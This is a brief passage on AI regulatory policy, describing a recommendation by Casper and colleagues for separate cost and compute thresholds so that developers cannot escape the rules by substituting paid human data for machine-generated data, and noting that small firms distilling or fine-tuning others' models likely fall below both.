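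Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. A developer that pays people to write its training data may spend a lot of money but use little compute, while one that generates data by machine may use a lot of compute but spend little money. Having both thresholds makes it harder to avoid the rules by substituting one for the other. A developer below both thresholds would still not be covered, and this is the most likely position for a small company that distils or fine-tunes someone else's model.
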